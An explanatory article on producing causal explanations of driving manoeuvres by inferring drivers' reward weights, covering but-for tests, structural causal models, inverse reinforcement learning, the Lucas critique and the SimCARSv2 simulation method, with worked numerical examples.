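# Explaining driving behaviour by inferring the driver's reward weights

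## What does it mean to explain a driver's manoeuvre causally?

A causal explanation of a driver's manoeuvre identifies the events and purposes that led the driver to brake, accelerate, turn or change lane. The driver may be a person or software. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence try to produce such explanations automatically from recordings of traffic, using concepts taken mostly from philosophy, law and statistics. Much of this work is based on the observation that identifying the cause of a manoeuvre requires working out what the driver would have done if events had gone differently, which depends on what the driver was trying to achieve.

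Two cars are driving in the same lane of a motorway. The car in front brakes. A moment later the car behind moves into the lane on its left and carries on at its old speed. Someone watching a recording asks why the car behind changed lane.

A crash investigator might want a causal explanation of a manoeuvre. Howard (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, gives two reasons for modelling how vehicles affect one another: determining who was at fault after a crash, and informing later laws, regulations and technology. An engineer may want to know whether an automated car moved over for a good reason or by luck. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes an automated car that is preparing to move left when another vehicle cuts in, so it brakes to a halt. Its passengers might reasonably ask why it did not slow gently, or hold its speed on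 the expectation that the other driver would yield.

None of these people can directly observe a human driver's reasoning. Software leaves more evidence, but Howard points out that it is often difficult to understand how a neural network produced its output. The investigator usually has a trajectory, a recorded sequence of a vehicle's positions, speeds and actions over time.

It is easy to write a plausible explanation for a trajectory, but the explanation may not be true. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the wording of explanations for automated driving, includes one that nearly fits the scene above, in which a car moves to the middle lane because another car is slowing in the left lane. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of driving scenes with annotated explanations, warns that a good score on its benchmark shows agreement with a verified explanation, but is not evidence that a model has recovered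 the decision process that caused the behaviour.

### The but-for test

The simplest way to test a causal claim comes from the law. The braking is a but-for cause, or necessary cause, of the lane change if the lane change would not have occurred without the braking. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes this as the standard legal test, and Howard ties it to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law.

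Kerkhove (2025), in *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems*, splits the but-for test into two conditions. The supposed cause and its effect must both have happened, and the effect must not happen when the cause is removed. A recording can establish the first condition but not the second, which concerns what would have happened if the front car had kept its speed. A statement about what would have happened is a counterfactual, and every but-for claim contains one.

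The test concerns single events. Kerkhove distinguishes it from general claims such as "being distracted while driving causes accidents", which may be true without showing what caused a particular crash. Similarly, braking may often cause lane changes, but this driver may have changed lanes to reach an exit. Howard describes one scene in two ways. In the first, the rear car's speed follows the front car's with a lag of one second. In the second, which is the form an investigator needs, the rear car braked at five seconds in response to the front car's braking at four.

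The but-for test has known faults. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause. Similarly, if a passenger in the rear car was about to tell the driver to move left, the lane change would still have happened a few seconds later without the braking. Halpern fixes this by holding some facts at their actual values while removing the cause. Billy's rock in fact never hit the bottle, so we keep it from hitting, and then the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. Howard uses the plain but-for test and acknowledges that it is the naive form.

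The test can also identify more causes than the questioner wanted. Howard describes a red car that pulls out to overtake while an oncoming green car speeds up, and the two collide. If both actions were necessary for the collision, each is a but-for cause. Dividing the blame then depends on other considerations, such as the order of the actions and the local law.

### Structural causal models

Nobody can observe the counterfactual world, so it has to be computed, usually with a structural causal model. Such a model is a set of variables. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, while each endogenous variable has an equation that shows how other variables produce its value. According to *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), these equations seem to go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later applied them to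 the causes of single events, a problem that philosophers had mostly approached through counterfactuals.

Three endogenous variables are enough for the motorway scene. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind the front car. Let V be the front car's speed, T the time to collision (the seconds until the cars would touch if neither changed speed), and L the lane change (1 for yes, 0 for no).

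- V = 20 if the front driver brakes, and 30 otherwise
- T = 40 / (30 − V)
- L = 1 if T is below 5, and 0 otherwise

The front driver brakes, so V is 20, T is 4 seconds and L is 1. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. If we set V to 30, the gap never closes, so T becomes infinite and L becomes 0. The braking is therefore a but-for cause of the lane change in this model.

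Intervening on a variable can change only its effects, whereas observing it can also give information about its causes. An analyst who sees that the rear car stayed in its lane can infer that the front car did not brake. But forcing the rear car to stay, by setting L to 0, does not change what the front car does, because L does not appear in the equation for V.

Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, work with a longer version of this chain, in which a slower car ahead raises the relative speed, which shortens the time to collision, which leads to a left lane change. They object that ordinary predictors take in all these quantities side by side. Such a predictor may learn that short times to collision go with lane changes without establishing whether the short time started the manoeuvre or only passed on the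 effect of the slow car. Their framework learns the causal links between variables from data, under expert constraints that forbid physically implausible links. Its average F1 score (which combines the share of correct predictions with the share of real manoeuvres caught) is above 95% in the last three seconds before a car crosses the lane marking. Despite this accuracy, Manzour and colleagues disclaim any definitive finding about real-world causes, and their interventions show only what follows under the learned structure.

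The same caution applies to the toy model, where the cause identified depends on which alternative one tries. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) notes that a but-for cause requires only that some other value of the variable would have avoided the effect. Had the front car slowed to 25 instead of 20, T would have been 8 seconds and the rear car would have stayed in its lane, so the cause is more precisely the hard braking. The explanation also depends on which variables the modeller includes. This model has no variable for traffic in the left lane, so it cannot produce the explanation that the driver moved over because there was room.

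The third equation has a deeper weakness. Physics determines the second equation, but nothing in physics makes a driver change lane at five seconds. That number represents a decision, and we can justify it only by appealing to what the driver wanted.

### Mechanistic and teleological explanation

A manoeuvre can be explained mechanistically, by citing preceding events ("because the car in front braked"), or teleologically, by citing the agent's purpose ("to keep up its speed without getting too close"). Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, tested how people use both kinds of explanation for driving. They showed 54 participants short animations drawn from 14 scenarios and asked them to explain one car's behaviour in different ways. Another 382 participants then rated the explanations.

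People often mixed the two kinds. Of 986 explanations, 719 (73%) contained at least two modes, counting counterfactual statements as a separate mode. Even when the instructions asked only for a description of what the car did, 38% of the answers referred to its goals or intentions. Raters judged an explanation better the more it seemed to be about the car's purposes, and this held equally whether or not the writers had believed the car was self-driving. Explanations written in response to a counterfactual prompt did slightly worse than the others.

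That last result doesn't count against the but-for test, because the ratings measure how satisfying an explanation is to read, while the test checks whether it is true. An explanation that cites a purpose can be satisfying and still be wrong. Gyevnar and colleagues also point out that such explanations can be stated as counterfactuals. If a car stops for pedestrians at a crossing, the mechanistic counterfactual is that without the pedestrians, the car would not have stopped. The teleological counterfactual is that if the car had not stopped, it would have hit them. In the motorway example, the teleological counterfactual is that if the rear car had stayed in its lane, it would have had to slow down or would have hit the car ahead.

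A full explanation of a planned action therefore usually needs both the event that changed the driver's situation and the purpose that made the change matter. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) give an example in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*: "Red overtaking caused green to slow down, as green wishes to prioritise safety".

A single purpose seldom explains a manoeuvre, though. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports that the experts consulted often found several overlapping reasons for a single manoeuvre. One expert connected environmental responsibility, cultural adaptation and risk reduction. Montese's automated car likewise has two aims, to change lane and to stay safe, and it brakes when it can no longer do both. Explaining that choice requires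 knowing how much weight each aim had relative to the other.

### The driver as a planner

A common way of representing such trade-offs is to model the driver as a planner. The planner lists the actions open to the driver, simulates the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and picks the action with the highest score. The score is the reward, a number that rates an outcome from the agent's own point of view. In the simplest version it is a weighted sum:

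R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is a reward metric, a measurable quantity such as final speed or headway (the distance to the car in front). Many papers call these metrics "features". Each w is a reward weight, which sets how much its metric counts toward the reward.

Suppose that the driver of the rear car puts a weight of 0.5 on speed, 0.4 on headway and 0.1 on staying in lane, and that each metric runs from 0 to 1. With invented but plausible values, the scene after the front car brakes looks like this:

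| Action | Speed | Headway | Staying in lane | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane, hold speed | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Stay in lane, slow down | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Change lane, hold speed | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.82 |

Changing lane has the highest reward, so the driver does it. Without the braking, staying in lane at the same speed would leave a tolerable headway of, say, 0.7, and its reward would rise to 0.88. Slowing down would give a full headway and a reward of 0.85, and changing lane would still have a reward of 0.82. The driver would therefore stay in lane at the same speed, so the braking passes the but-for test, as it did in the three-equation model. Here, though, weights replace the arbitrary five-second threshold. They also supply the teleological half of the answer, which is that this driver cares a good deal about speed and little about staying in lane.

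Howard and colleagues favour a weighted sum mainly because people can read the weights easily. However, a high score on any metric can then make up for a low score on any other. In the table, driving into the car ahead still scores 0.60, which is one reason a working system needs a separate metric for collisions.

A planner with fixed weights is a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. The calculation above derived behaviour from weights, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward an agent optimises from its observed behaviour. There is hardly any alternative for a human driver, because nobody can read the driver's weights directly.

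All this assumes that drivers pick the action that best serves their aims, an assumption that Howard and colleagues state openly and take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The main example is a chess computer. One could predict its next move by tracing the electricity through its circuits or following its program line by line. In practice, its opponent does better to ask which move would be most rational, given the computer's information, the rules and an "optimally weighted hierarchy of goals" such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence. Reward weights express such a hierarchy in numbers.

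Dennett treats the intentional stance as a tool to adopt when it works, without claiming that the computer really has beliefs and desires. The stance can therefore be applied to an automated car as well as to a human driver, but it can leave more than one explanation for the same behaviour. Dennett observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first adjust what we think the person knew or how we think they weighted their goals, and only later doubt that they are rational. A driver who follows too closely may care little about headway or may not have noticed how small the gap was, and the trajectory can look the same in both cases.

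Dennett defends the intentional stance by pointing to its successful predictions, and anyone can check a prediction about a chess move by waiting for the move. To pass the but-for test, an explanation also needs a prediction of what the driver would have done in a scene that never happened, so no recording exists to check that prediction.

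## Why can the wrong reward give the wrong cause?

Predicting what a driver would have done requires a model of the driver, and the prediction depends on the model's weights. The weights in the motorway example were only illustrative. A driver with different weights might have changed lane even if the car in front had not braked.

Howard and colleagues argue that even if drivers in real traffic do maximise some reward, it is difficult to infer accurately what caused a driver's plan "without capturing what is of importance to the agent". The argument has five steps. In their notation, A is the car whose manoeuvre needs explaining and C is the car whose action may have caused it.

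1. C's braking caused A to change lane only if A would not have changed lane had C not braked.
2. A's driver plans, so what A would have done is whatever the driver would have planned in that other situation.
3. The driver chooses the plan with the highest reward, so the plan depends on the driver's reward.
4. Two different rewards can favour the same action in the situation that occurred and different actions in the situation that did not.
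5. An explainer (the person or program producing the explanation) with the wrong reward can therefore predict the lane change correctly and still be wrong about whether the braking caused it.

The first step is the but-for test, which has known faults. The second and third steps depend on modelling the driver as a planner, so the argument doesn't cover a driver who swerves by reflex. The fourth step is only a claim of possibility, so a single example is enough to establish it.

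### Two drivers who make the same lane change

Suppose A's driver cares about two metrics, speed and headway, each scored from 0 to 1. C is travelling a little slower than A's driver would like. The left lane is faster but has slightly less room. If C brakes, staying behind it means driving slowly and uncomfortably close to it. The last two columns give the rewards for two possible drivers, with the weight on speed listed before the weight on headway.

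| Situation | A's action | Speed | Headway | Reward, weights (0.8, 0.2) | Reward, weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C brakes | Keep lane | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| C brakes | Change lane | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| C does not brake | Keep lane | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| C does not brake | Change lane | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The driver who favours speed changes lane whether or not C brakes, so the braking is not a but-for cause of the lane change. The driver who favours headway also changes lane when C brakes, but without the braking would have stayed, because staying would have scored 0.86 and changing lane 0.82. The braking is therefore a but-for cause of that driver's lane change. An investigator who attributed the first driver's weights to the second would correctly predict the lane change but wrongly conclude that C's braking made no difference.

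We can't tell the two drivers apart from the lane change alone. Once C has braked, changing lane is better by 0.5 on both speed and headway, so it gets the higher reward under every non-negative weighting (unless both weights are zero). This is still a problem if we assume that drivers choose with some randomness and pick the better action more reliably when its lead in reward is large. For any weights that sum to 1, the lead is 0.5, so both drivers would be equally likely to change lane.

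Ruling out the braking as a but-for cause of the speed-loving driver's lane change does not show that the faster left lane was the cause. Suppose that C brakes but the left lane is no faster than A's own lane was before C braked. Changing lane then scores 0.7 for speed and 0.8 for headway, which gives a reward of 0.72, still far above the 0.38 for staying behind C. The driver would still change lane, so the left lane's speed is not a but-for cause either. The driver would have stayed only if C had not braked and the left lane had been no faster, because staying would then have earned 0.74 and changing lane 0.72. Each circumstance was enough without the other, so the plain but-for test misses both, as it missed Suzy's throw.

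### How accurate do the weights have to be?

Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on headway. If C does not brake, the two rewards are:

- Keep lane: 0.7w + 0.9(1 − w)
- Change lane: 0.9w + 0.8(1 − w)

The reward for changing lane minus the reward for the other action is 0.2w − 0.1(1 − w) = 0.3w − 0.1, where w is the speed weight. This difference is positive only when w is above 1/3, so the braking is a but-for cause if w is below 1/3 but not if it is above. At exactly 1/3, the two actions have equal reward.

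The explainer's estimate needs to fall on the same side of this boundary as the true weight, and the size of the error matters much less. An estimate of 0.4 for a true speed weight of 0.95 is very poor but still leads to the correct conclusion about the braking, whereas an estimate of 0.3 for a true weight of 0.35 is good but leads to the wrong one.

Where the boundary lies depends on the scene. If C had been almost as fast as the left lane, so that keeping lane without the braking scored 0.88 for speed, the boundary would be at 5/6. Even the driver with a speed weight of 0.8 would then have stayed in lane. Some scenes have no boundary. If keeping lane without the braking had scored 0.95 for speed and 0.9 for headway, it would have beaten changing lane on both metrics. The braking would then be a but-for cause for any driver who cared about either metric, and an explainer could identify it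 as one without estimating any weights.

If the boundary does matter and the explainer cannot determine which side of it the driver is on, the explainer can still give a conditional answer. In the original scene, it could report that if the driver gave speed less than a third of the total weight, the braking caused the lane change.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

The example supports the claim that an explainer must know whatever decides the particular counterfactual in question. It counts against the stronger claim that an explainer must know the driver's true reward, because infinitely many weightings on the same side of 1/3 lead to the same conclusion. Howard and colleagues also ask for less than the true reward, since they write of approximating a driver's motivations. Their reward profile includes a constant that adds the same amount to the reward of every action. Its value cannot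 affect which action scores highest, so an explainer does not need to get it right.

The strong thesis is more plausible when the explanation includes a purpose. Speed weights of 0.4 and 0.95 both imply that A would have changed lane anyway. But a driver with a weight of 0.4 cares more about headway than about speed, while one with a weight of 0.95 cares about almost nothing except speed. The explanation that the driver wanted above all to go faster is therefore true only of the second driver.

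The explainer's list of metrics can also be wrong. Suppose A's driver moved left to reach a junction and would have done so whatever C did. An explainer who considers only speed and headway, and settles on a speed weight of 0.8, will correctly conclude that the braking was not a but-for cause but will give the wrong purpose. With a speed weight of 0.2, the explainer will get both the cause and the purpose wrong.

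Howard and colleagues suspect that a similar problem makes their own system miss some real causal links. They suggest that if no metric captures what a driver cares about, the fitting procedure may put weight on other metrics as proxies. The simulated driver may then behave differently from the real one in the counterfactual scene, causing the system to miss a cause. They report no experiment that isolates this effect.

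### The Lucas critique

Economists met a similar problem when governments began using statistical models of the economy to choose policies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a hypothetical policy. The equations in such a model summarise the decisions of households and firms. Those decisions depend on what people expect to happen, so a new policy can change the equations.

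Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. In a simplified version of his model, firms produce more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected:

output above normal = c × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people expect inflation of 2% and the actual rate varies around it. In a year with 4% inflation, output is above normal by 2c. An economist with many years of such data would find a stable relationship between inflation and output and could use it to forecast. But if the government held inflation at 4% to raise output permanently, people would come to expect 4%. The difference in the brackets would then return to zero, and the extra output would disappear.

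These errors can be large. Other economists had estimated the effects of a tax credit for business investment as if firms believed it was permanent. Lucas considered a credit that firms know is temporary, staying off for five years on average and then on for one. Switching on this credit would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, because firms would hurry to invest while it lasted. Lucas thought that a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this figure somewhat.

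The counterpart in driving is a rule that describes behaviour without referring to the driver's reward, such as "change lane if the time to collision is below five seconds". The rule might fit every recording from a stretch of motorway. Suppose a new kind of automated car becomes common there, and drivers learn that it brakes often but only briefly. They would have less reason to change lane when it braked, so the rule would fail even though the drivers' goals had not changed. An analyst who knew their reward could work out how they would respond to the new traffic.

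Economists often infer people's preferences for this reason. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare this work with IRL and find that the two fields developed similar mathematics for different purposes. Economists mainly want to predict what people would do under other policies, whereas IRL researchers mainly want to train machines from demonstrations. Howard and colleagues borrow from IRL, but their purpose is closer to the economists'.

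Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that economists could not tell from past data what a cut would do. They therefore estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated how buyers would behave under different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off while raising more revenue and cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

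The Lucas critique supports the strong thesis less than it may seem to, because removing one instance of braking is not like introducing a new economic policy. Every day, drivers follow both cars that brake and cars that don't, and a single rule could describe what they do in both cases. Rawat and Rust accept that models that describe only behaviour can answer some counterfactual questions when the historical data vary enough. For an automated car, an engineer may even be able to rerun the car's own driving policy on the altered scene.

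A human driver is harder to treat in this way, because most of the relevant recordings show other people. Suppose that 60% of drivers in A's position change lane even when the car in front does not brake. We can't tell from that figure whether this driver was one of them, which is what we need to know to answer the causal question. An accurate predictor may not help either. Manzour and colleagues' lane-change predictor, for instance, scored highly on manoeuvres that took place, so its score provides no direct evidence about manoeuvres that did not.

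### Marschak's maxim

Lucas acknowledged that the founders of econometrics, Jacob Marschak in particular, had anticipated most of his criticisms. Marschak's work is also a precedent for the weak thesis. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) credits a 1953 paper by Marschak with the observation that many policy questions can be answered without a full model of people's preferences and constraints. Some combination of the model's parameters is often enough, as long as the policy does not change that combination, and the combination is often much easier to estimate than the separate parameters. Heckman calls this principle Marschak's maxim.

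In the lane-change example, the combination is 0.2 times the speed weight minus 0.1 times the headway weight. Only its sign matters, so an explainer just needs to know whether the speed weight is more than half the headway weight. Doubling both weights doesn't change the sign. Adding a weight on comfort wouldn't change it either if the two actions were equally comfortable.

One of Heckman's examples shows when such shortcuts work. In a simple model, students go to college if the extra earnings they expect exceed the cost. An economist who knows how enrolment responds to tuition can then predict how it would respond to an equal change in expected earnings, even if those earnings have never changed before. This works because both are amounts of money, so a dollar of extra earnings offsets a dollar of tuition. Speed and headway have no common unit, so the weights are needed to determine how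 much headway a driver would give up for a given gain in speed. An explainer can often ignore the rest of the reward but needs at least a rough idea of this trade-off.

*Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) provides a general way to describe what an explainer needs. It distinguishes the models under consideration, the facts the data can establish and the quantity the analyst wants to know. The data are enough to answer a question if every model that fits the facts implies the same answer, even if those models differ in other ways.

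In the driving example, the models are all the speed weights from 0 to 1, and the known fact is that A changed lane after C braked. Every weight fits that fact, so it does not determine the exact weight or whether the braking caused the lane change. Suppose the recording also shows A following C for a minute before the braking, with the left lane open and the same speeds and headways as in the "C does not brake" rows of the table. A driver with a speed weight above 1/3 would already have moved over. Only weights below 1/3 fit both facts, and the braking was a but-for cause under all of them, so we can answer the causal question without knowing the exact weight.

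That conclusion assumes that the driver had noticed the open lane and wanted the same things throughout the minute. Without such assumptions, even knowing the reward exactly at the moment of the lane change might not be enough to identify the cause.

### Beliefs and changing weights

The scores in the table represent what the driver expects to happen, and drivers can be mistaken. The driver with a weight of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on headway would have stayed in lane if C had not braked. Suppose this driver tends to underestimate gaps, and would have judged the headway behind C to be 0.8 instead of 0.9. Staying in lane would then have seemed worth 0.78 and changing lane 0.82, so the driver would have changed lane even if C had not braked. The weights are the same, but the braking is no longer a but-for cause. Accordingly, Rawat and Rust describe structural economics as an attempt to infer people's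 beliefs as well as their preferences.

The event under investigation might also change the driver's reward weights. In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, a review of a book on structural econometrics, Rust warns that there may be no parameters that stay the same when policies change. If that is also true of drivers, a reward inferred in the observed world may not apply in the counterfactual one.

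A driver might normally have a speed weight of 0.2 but become impatient when someone brakes in front, which raises it to 0.8. If an explainer correctly infers the weight of 0.8 at the moment of the lane change and uses it for both the actual world and the one without the braking, the calculation implies that the driver would have changed lane anyway. This is wrong, because without the braking the driver would have stayed patient and kept to the same lane, so the braking was a but-for cause. Howard and colleagues infer a driver's weights at the moment of decision, partly to capture momentary lapses of judgement, and then use the same weights to plan in both worlds.

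## How can reward weights be inferred from a single manoeuvre?

A driver's weights at the moment of decision have to be inferred from only one manoeuvre. That may reveal little, since the two drivers in the lane-change example made the same choice with opposite priorities. Howard and colleagues get more information from a manoeuvre by simulating what else the driver could have done. Their program searches for weights that give high rewards to outcomes resembling the real one and low rewards to the rest. In the thesis, Howard calls it SimCARSv2, the second version of a "Simulation-based Causal Analysis and Reasoning System".

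Most IRL infers a reward that persists across many observations. Howard instead fits a single instant, because this should imitate the driver's planning at that instant more accurately and allows a teleological explanation of the particular act. Drivers' motives vary over time, and some of what they do looks irrational. Weights averaged over an hour of patient driving would not explain a minute in which the driver lost patience. But Howard concedes that instantaneous motivations "can prove unreliable", because if a metric is missing, the fit may give weight to others more or less at random.

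### From a track to an action

A trajectory contains positions and speeds but not the driver's decisions. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) proposes a way to extract those decisions. It assumes that a driver sets a goal, such as reaching a certain speed by a certain time, and then accelerates or brakes to meet it. Sustained acceleration or braking therefore suggests that the driver has set a new speed goal.

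SimCARSv2 marks the possible start of a speed change whenever acceleration or deceleration rises to 0.1 metres per second squared, and a possible end whenever it falls back below that level. It accepts a start and end as a speed goal if they are at least 2.5 seconds apart and the speed has changed by at least 1 metre per second between them. Otherwise it tries the next possible end, so brief braking may become part of a longer action.

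The thesis adds lane goals. A lane change counts if the car stays in its new lane for half a second, and the program dates the decision to 2.5 seconds before the car entered that lane. It then merges the two lists into actions, each with a target speed, a target lane and a time for reaching each.

Suppose a car slows from 30 to 24 metres per second between the fifth and ninth seconds of a recording. The program records that, at five seconds, the driver decided to reach 24 metres per second by nine seconds and stay in the same lane. It takes this goal from what the car did, so if the driver had meant to slow to 20 but the traffic cleared, the recorded goal would still be 24.

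### Simulating the alternatives

The program next returns to the moment of decision and simulates other actions. Howard's planner combines 19 target speeds, from 0 to 45 metres per second in steps of 2.5, with the nearby lanes and with target times up to five seconds ahead. A controller converts each action into motor torque and steering, and a physical model calculates how the car would move, accounting for air resistance and collisions. The recordings do not give the cars' masses, so the program estimates them from the cars' lengths and widths.

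Five quantities describe each outcome:

- lt, the lane changes, with a sign for their direction
- fs, the final speed in metres per second
- dh, the headway in metres
- ef, the largest external force on the car in newtons
- ad, whether the car achieved the action's goals (1 or 0)

From these, the program calculates five reward metrics.

| Metric | Formula | What a positive weight rewards |
|---|---|---|
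| Lane change | r₀ = 1 / (1 + e^lt) | Moving in one direction across the road |
| Headway | r₁ = dh / (2 × fs), up to a maximum of 1 | A gap of up to two seconds |
| High speed | r₂ = e^(0.05(fs − 31.3)) | Finishing faster |
| Low speed | r₃ = e^(−0.05fs) | Finishing slower |
| No collision | r₄ = 1 if ef is below 1,000, otherwise 0 | Avoiding a crash |

The total reward is the weighted sum of these metrics plus a constant. The headway formula follows the two-second rule that driving authorities often recommend. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres in two seconds, so a gap of 45 metres scores 0.75.

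The 31.3 in the high-speed formula, about 70 miles per hour, does not discourage speeding, even though Howard and colleagues describe it as a speed limit. The metric keeps rising above that speed. Changing the number would only multiply the metric by a constant, and the regression would cancel this out by adjusting the weight.

The formula for the collision metric gives 1 when the force is below 1,000 newtons, but the text of both the paper and the thesis says the metric is 1 when the force is above that threshold. The authors probably intended the formula, since they interpret a positive weight as a wish to avoid a crash. Reversing the metric would mislead anyone interpreting the weight, but it wouldn't change the planner's choices, because the regression would reverse the sign of the weight and adjust the constant to compensate.

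### Similarity as a substitute for reward

The regression needs a target reward for each simulated outcome, but nobody knows how much the driver would have liked it. Howard and colleagues assume that the closer an outcome is to what actually happened, the more the driver would have liked it. They measure the distance d between the simulated and real outcomes and set the target to e^(−d). The target is 1 when the outcomes are identical and falls to about 0.37 at a distance of 1.

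The distance combines differences in all five quantities, with a prime marking the simulated outcome:

d = 0.1 × √[100(lt − lt′)² + s² + 0.1g² + 0.01(ef − ef′)² + 100(ad − ad′)²]

Here s is the difference in final speed divided by the average of the two speeds. Howard uses a relative difference because the difference between 0 and 10 metres per second matters more than the difference between 60 and 70. The difference in headway is g, where each headway is first divided by the car's speed to give a gap in seconds, because drivers usually want more room at higher speeds.

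The authors chose the numbers in front of the terms by hand, and these numbers decide what counts as similar. Suppose the driver finished at 30 metres per second in the same lane. Changing one quantity at a time gives these targets:

| Difference from the real outcome | Distance | Target reward |
|---|---|---|
| Final speed of 20 instead of 30 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gap longer by one second | 0.03 | 0.97 |
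| One lane change | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Goals not achieved | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Largest external force higher by 100 newtons | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Slowing by a third barely lowers the target, while changing lane at the same speed lowers it by almost two thirds. Even a carefully chosen speed would therefore have little effect on the targets. Someone who thought speed mattered more could choose other scales and get different weights from the same manoeuvre.

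The force term may have an unintended effect. It seems to be meant mainly to separate crashes from safe outcomes, but the external force also includes air resistance. With the drag figure in the thesis, air resistance is roughly 120 newtons greater at 35 metres per second than at 30. Under the formula as written, finishing 5 metres per second faster therefore counts as a bigger difference than changing lane. Finishing slower has no such effect, because air resistance is then greatest at the start of the manoeuvre.

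The last term, whether the car achieved its goals, causes a different problem because it heavily affects the target but none of the reward metrics measures it. If a simulated action requires more acceleration than the engine can provide, the car misses its goal and the target drops. The regression can account for that drop only through speed, headway, lane or collisions, so the inferred weights may wrongly indicate that the driver dislikes high speed.

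### Solving for the weights

Each simulated action gives one equation, which sets the action's weighted sum of metrics equal to its target. The equations usually far outnumber the six unknowns (five weights and the constant), so no set of weights satisfies them all. Linear regression finds the least-squares solution, which minimises the sum of the squared errors.

A smaller example with three actions and two metrics can be worked by hand. It leaves out the constant, which would not change the fitted rewards here.

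| Action | Headway | Speed | Target if the driver braked | Fitted reward | Target if the driver held speed | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Hold speed | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Accelerate | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the driver braked, the best-fitting weights are about 0.95 on headway and 0.02 on speed. Braking has the highest reward under these weights, so a planner using them would also brake. The weights also make sense for a driver who slowed down to leave more room.

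If the driver held speed, the inferred weights are about 0.43 and 0.58, which give all three actions a reward of 0.67. The fit therefore fails to recover the driver's choice, because a planner with these weights would select an action according to how its software breaks ties.

More data of the same kind would not help. On both metrics, the score for holding speed is exactly halfway between the scores for the other two actions, so its weighted sum is always the average of theirs. It ties with them when the weights on headway and speed are in the ratio 3 to 4, but it can never beat both. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, prove that such ties are exceptional, because for almost every set of positive weights, all the options tied for best have identical scores on every metric.

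Small changes in the scores can determine whether any positive weights would select holding speed. If it had scored 0.65 and 0.75, the same targets would give it a fitted reward of 0.71, against 0.66 for each of the others. If it had scored 0.55 and 0.65, no positive weights could make it even tie for first place, although neither alternative beats it on both metrics. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes an interface for weighing up several objectives, uses the standard term "unsupported" for compromises that a weighted sum can never select. A planner with positive weights would not choose such a compromise, even though a driver sensibly could.

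### Preferring a middle speed

The two speed metrics in SimCARSv2 ease this problem. A single metric that rises with speed can only describe a driver who wants to go as fast or as slowly as possible. Combining a rising exponential with a falling one allows the reward to peak at a speed in between.

The peak appears only if both weights are negative. Two positive weights make the extremes attractive and the middle unattractive, while one positive and one negative weight make the reward rise or fall steadily. If w₂ is the weight on high speed and w₃ the weight on low speed, and both are negative, the preferred speed is:

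15.65 + 10 × ln(w₃ / w₂) metres per second

Equal weights give a preferred speed of 15.65. For a preferred speed of 25, w₃ has to be about 2.5 times w₂.

Suppose a driver holds a speed of 25 and the alternatives are 20 and 30. The targets are 1 for the speed held and 0.5 for each alternative. The regression now fits all three targets exactly, with a weight of −10.9 on high speed, −27.8 on low speed and a constant of 16.9. With these weights, the planner would also hold speed.

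The lane metric isn't paired with another metric in this way. A lane change scores 0.73 in one direction and 0.27 in the other, and staying scores 0.5, halfway between. If the lanes on either side are otherwise equally good, no weight on this metric can make staying the best choice. Any preference for staying has to come from differences in speed, headway or the risk of a crash.

The solution for speed also weakens the main argument for a linear reward, which is that people can read it. A reader who took the weights of −10.9 and −27.8 separately would conclude that the driver disliked both high and low speeds. The reader has to combine them in the formula above to find that the driver wanted to drive at 25.

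Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, suggest that listing all the metrics and weights may be the most complete way to communicate a reward, but point out that people may not be able to work out the resulting behaviour. They expect such lists to work best in simple settings and demonstrations of behaviour in complex ones, and they propose an experiment to test this. Howard and colleagues consider adding a neural network, mainly to check the weighted sum rather than replace it.

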